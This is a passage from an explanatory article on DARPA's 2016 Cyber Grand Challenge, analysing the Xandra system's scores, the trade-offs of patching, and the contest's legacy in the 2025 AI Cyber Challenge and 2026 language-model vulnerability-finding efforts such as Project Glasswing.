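Zipr was the only tool to pass the simple test on every binary, but that test often did little more than display the program's help text. In the first version of the study, Zipr had passed on 81% of the binaries. Schulte and colleagues warn that Zipr and ddisasm probably did better on these binaries than they would on unfamiliar ones, because their developers had received partial results from the study and fixed specific failures. Zipr's output was on average about 40% larger than the original, twice the growth that the contest allowed without penalty.

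Zipr has since become useful for attack as well as defence. Zafl, a plug-in for it, adds the instructions that AFL needs to record which parts of a program have run. When a program's source code was unavailable, fuzzers had relied on slower tools such as QEMU, the emulator that Xandra's fuzzing pods used. According to Hiser and colleagues, fuzzing a program altered by Zafl finds bugs about as well as fuzzing one prepared by a compiler.

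Other projects have tried to make relocation less predictable. In DARPA's Cyber Fault-tolerant Attack Recovery programme, Zipr produced several versions of a web server that ran side by side on the same input. Their address ranges did not overlap, so an attack that relied on a particular address would crash at least one version, and the crash would expose the attack.

Helix++, a later Virginia project, gives users different versions of the same program. Davidson, Hiser and Nguyen-Tuong (2023) describe a library of software packages that holds many hardened variants of each program and can retire a variant after one or more uses. An attacker who studies one user's copy learns less about the next user's, whereas Xandra's rivals could download the exact binary they were about to attack. The group tested this on ACCORD, a system that Virginia's public universities use to analyse sensitive research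 data, starting with its Python interpreter. By 2023 the mechanism worked, but the group was still arranging with ACCORD's administrators to introduce it to users.

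## What second place showed about automated attack and defence

Mayhem won the final with 270,042 points, ahead of Xandra with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish with 254,452, according to Communications of the ACM. Davidson's ranking of the teams on the three scoring factors puts Xandra first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation, the factor that rewarded attacks. Mayhem came first in availability but sixth of seven in both security and evaluation. A system could evidently win by keeping its services running, even if it ranked near the bottom in attack and defence.

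### A system that did nothing

fuzyll used DARPA's data to estimate the score of an imaginary system that never patched or attacked anything. For each service in each round, this idle system got 200 points, or 100 if any finalist had successfully attacked any rival's copy of the service. It finished with 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000.

| System | Total | Compared with doing nothing | Security rank | Availability rank | Attack rank |
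|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

fuzyll adds two caveats. The calculation relies on DARPA's scoring, which fuzyll had not fully audited. Also, some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the flaw. They might have worked on an idle system, in which case 258,500 is too high. A further problem is that an idle system would have been an easy target, and its rivals' extra points might have pushed it out of third place.

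Mayhem's malfunction provides a check on the estimate. fuzyll reports that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it took too long to receive data. Its score matched the do-nothing figure exactly in every round from 71 to 94, so the estimate is probably sound for at least that quarter of the contest.

In round 2, Xandra scored 1,700, when doing nothing would have scored 2,600. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists five services that Xandra replaced, out of 14 in play. Its score exactly matches the total if those five scored zero, one breached service scored 100 and eight intact ones scored 200 each. Mechanical Phish replaced nine services and scored 850, while Mayhem and Rubeus replaced none and scored 2,631 and 2,900.

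After round 5, Xandra was 1,592 points behind the idle system. Then its defences and attacks began to help its score, and from round 10 to round 21 it earned 342 to 575 points more than the idle system each round. It took the lead in round 12 and was 5,858 points ahead after round 24. Its lead shrank to 1,438 over the next 59 rounds, then a late recovery raised it to 3,536.

Mayhem built its whole lead over the idle system in the first 30 rounds. It was then 11,701 points ahead, and it lost only 159 of those points in the remaining 66 rounds. Xandra, which was working properly, lost 1,207 over the same period, so Mayhem outscored it by 1,048 points despite malfunctioning.

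### When a patch was worth its cost

A team could score well by doing nothing, because successful attacks were rare and every patch took a service offline for a round. The finalists proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) reproduces a message from Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, who wrote that most of the flaws were stack overflows and that at least five of the 20 sets contained flaws their developers had not intended. He counted only one legitimate attack that corrupted the heap.

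Suppose that a rival has broken into a service and would keep doing so for *k* more rounds. If the owner leaves the service alone, it earns 100 points a round, or 100*k* in total. If the owner patches it, the service earns nothing in the first of those rounds and 200 in each of the others, or 200(*k* − 1). Patching is better when

200(*k* − 1) > 100*k*

which means that *k* must be greater than 2. At exactly two rounds the choices are equal. The owner's own attacks on rivals' copies do not change the threshold, because they multiply both sides by the same amount.

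This assumes a perfect patch. If the patch reduces availability to 0.75, the service earns only 150 points in each later round, and the breach would have to last more than three rounds for patching to gain points overall. At an availability of 0.5, patching never gains points overall.

fuzyll's totals imply that the services were in play for a combined 1,422 rounds, and that somebody had a working attack in 259 of those. The 20 services that were breached were therefore open to attack for an average of 13 rounds each, so a good patch for any of them was usually worthwhile. A patch for one of the other 62 lost a team 200 points with no benefit. Price and colleagues conclude that teams would have scored more by waiting for a successful attack before patching.

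In Davidson's table of "defensive gains", Xandra lost 13,441 points on services that nobody breached and gained 15,071 on the others, for a net gain of 1,630. Replacing each of the 62 safe services once would account for 12,400 points of the loss, and slower programs or second replacements may account for the rest. Xandra's gain on vulnerable services was the largest of any finalist's, which supports its first place in security, but patching so widely cancelled most of that gain.

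Mayhem patched far more selectively. It gained less on vulnerable services, 8,849 points, but lost only 477 on safe ones. The other five systems all lost more from defending themselves than they gained. Mechanical Phish lost 25,308 points on services that nobody breached, 11,867 more than Xandra did. It finished 7,584 points behind Xandra, so it would have come second if it had lost no more than Xandra on those services.

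### The breach that lasted twelve rounds

The contest archive conflicts with Davidson's claim that rivals bypassed Xandra's defences in only one round, on one service. The service was probably YAN01_00016, written by Lok Yan of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and rivals got past Xandra's defences on it in twelve consecutive rounds.

The program imitated a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records measurements of a computer's memory. Yan describes two flaws in it. One was an ordinary buffer overflow that an overlong command could trigger. The other came from the measuring function. A user could set a register to zero, have the program combine it with any stretch of memory using an operation called XOR, and print the result. Because XOR with zero leaves a value unchanged, these commands could print the secret page.

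In round 79, Xandra and Galactica each broke into all six rivals' copies of the service. No attacks on it were recorded in earlier rounds, so neither system could have copied the other's attack from earlier traffic. Xandra's exploit developer said the system was quick when it did find an exploit, and this round is better evidence for that claim than the overall scores are.

Xandra also patched quickly. Lunge Technology records that Xandra fielded a new version in round 80, and every attack on it failed from round 81 to round 83. Galactica and Crspy attacked it successfully in round 84. At least two rivals did so in every remaining round of the final, and four did from round 91.

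It is unclear why the attacks began to work. Rivals had been able to study Xandra's replacement for several rounds and may have adapted their attacks to it. They may also have used the leak, which Xandra's control-flow checks would not have stopped.

Assuming full availability, Xandra lost about 2,070 points to the breach over the twelve rounds, because the breach halved the value of a service on which Xandra was successfully attacking three to five rivals at a time. A working second patch would have put Xandra ahead by the third round. Galactica and Mechanical Phish replaced their versions in round 86, but Lunge Technology lists no replacement by Xandra in that round.

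The "one challenge set" part of Davidson's claim may still be right. The archive also records successful attacks on Xandra on programs by Kaprica Security (round 23), Rogers (round 64) and Schmidt (round 73), but marks none of the three as having got through defences. Even with the correction, Xandra's security record was strong.

### DARPA's case and the sceptics'

DARPA (2016) presented the final as a first step towards changing the balance between attackers and defenders. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, wanted to "break past the reactive patch cycle we're living in today". Mike Walker hoped that automation might eventually overcome the advantages of attackers, who need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.

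In a single day the machines produced 421 new pieces of security software, according to Communications of the ACM. Walker was most impressed that one of them had demonstrated a version of the Sendmail flaw, which was so hard to find that researchers had published papers on why automatic tools missed it. Davidson concluded that the contest had shown that fully automated defence was achievable, but that the systems had missed many vulnerabilities.

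Dave Aitel, a security researcher, doubted that the scores measured the right thing. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Manouchehri, 2017) reproduces an exchange in which Aitel asked whether the final score was "essentially noise for the thing we actually care about", which was whether some systems could find bugs that others could not. He also asked how much a constraint solver added to a fuzzer, and which bugs nobody could find. In a later discussion with Nighswander, Aitel complained that the scores gave performance so much weight, and pointed out that Mayhem had won "despite being basically off for half the contest".

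The totals partly reflected real differences between the systems. Mayhem's early lead over the idle system was large and grew steadily for more than 20 rounds. But Aitel was right that the totals are a poor measure of how well a system found bugs. Mechanical Phish exploited the most services and still finished below the idle system, largely because it replaced so many programs that were in no danger. Xandra therefore owes much of its second place to making only an average number of unnecessary patches.

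DEF CON, a hacking conference, opened in Las Vegas on the same day as the final. The organisers of its capture-the-flag tournament invited Mayhem to play against human teams. Walker predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 with 72,047 points, while the team above it had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. Xandra did not take part, so there is no direct comparison between it and human experts.

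Walker was not discouraged, and compared the Cyber Grand Challenge to the first all-machine chess tournament, which the Association for Computing Machinery held in 1970. Computers then were much weaker than the best human players, and competing against one another helped to improve them.

### One machine for attack and defence

The contest required every system to both attack and defend, and systems that did well at one tended to do well at the other. Four of the seven finalists had the same rank for security as for attack. Some of this correlation has nothing to do with shared technology, because a system that stops working, as Mayhem did, will do badly at both. Xandra was the biggest exception, probably because its generic defences did not depend on its attack software.

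A system that was attacked could copy the attack from its recorded traffic and use it on everyone else. Jordan Wiens, who helped to analyse the final, confirmed in the discussion with Nighswander that teams did this. A new attack might therefore give the attacker only a brief advantage, unless the attacker also patched its own copy of the vulnerable program.

Defenders could exploit the same habit of studying rivals. Wiens identifies Rubeus as the system that planted fake flaws in the replacement versions of its services. In some cases a rival already had a working attack on a Rubeus service when Rubeus fielded a new version that kept the real flaw and added a fake one. The rival then switched to the fake flaw and stopped scoring.

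One team also used its attacks to damage availability. Price and colleagues report that the team's attack stole the secret data and then put the victim's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time that the victim's other services needed. The victim would have had trouble identifying the cause.

All seven systems had to keep their own services working while they attacked. A criminal with the same technology would not have to, and could use the bug-finding tools without the patching tools. The contest does not show that such technology favours defenders in general. It would do so only if defenders found flaws before attackers did and installed the repairs quickly.

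### From 2016 to 2026

DARPA returned to the problem with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated on the contest. GrammaTech and its partners designed VERSATIL for it. Seven of 42 teams reached the final at DEF CON in 2025.

Xandra's targets were small programs written for the 2016 contest. Entrants in the new contest instead worked on real open-source software, with access to its source code and the help of language models, and they did not attack one another.

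Early language-model agents were better at fixing flaws than at finding them. *BountyBench* (2025) tested agents on real systems and gave them up to three attempts at each task. Three coding agents patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5% to 57.5%, but the best agent at finding flaws detected only 12.5%. Language models then improved rapidly at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

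By late 2026, AI was finding flaws faster than people could check and fix them. In April, Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the project's results up to 2 November by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The project had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 flaws that it had reported to the software's maintainers and were still awaiting a fix, and only 217 that were fixed.

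The gap is real, but comparing 217 with 37,966 exaggerates it. The larger figure is the number of candidates a model generated, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them. The smaller figure probably omits some repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. On 30 November, EconoTimes reported a higher count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities, which is still only about one in eight.

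Much of the delay comes from checking candidate vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It began letting maintainers request scans and assess the results themselves, which moves the work to people who are often already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

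Xandra never faced this bottleneck. The referee automatically checked every attack and tested every replacement, and Xandra could patch its own server without permission. Installing a patch meant one round offline, which lasted less than six minutes on average. Maintainers of real software have to decide whether a report is correct and whether a fix will break something for their users, and the users then have to install the fix.

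Slow repair becomes more dangerous as flaws get easier to find, because somebody else may find the same flaw before it is fixed. In November, Anthropic cut the time it waits before disclosing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz reports that the 30-day deadline takes effect in 2027 (*Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026).
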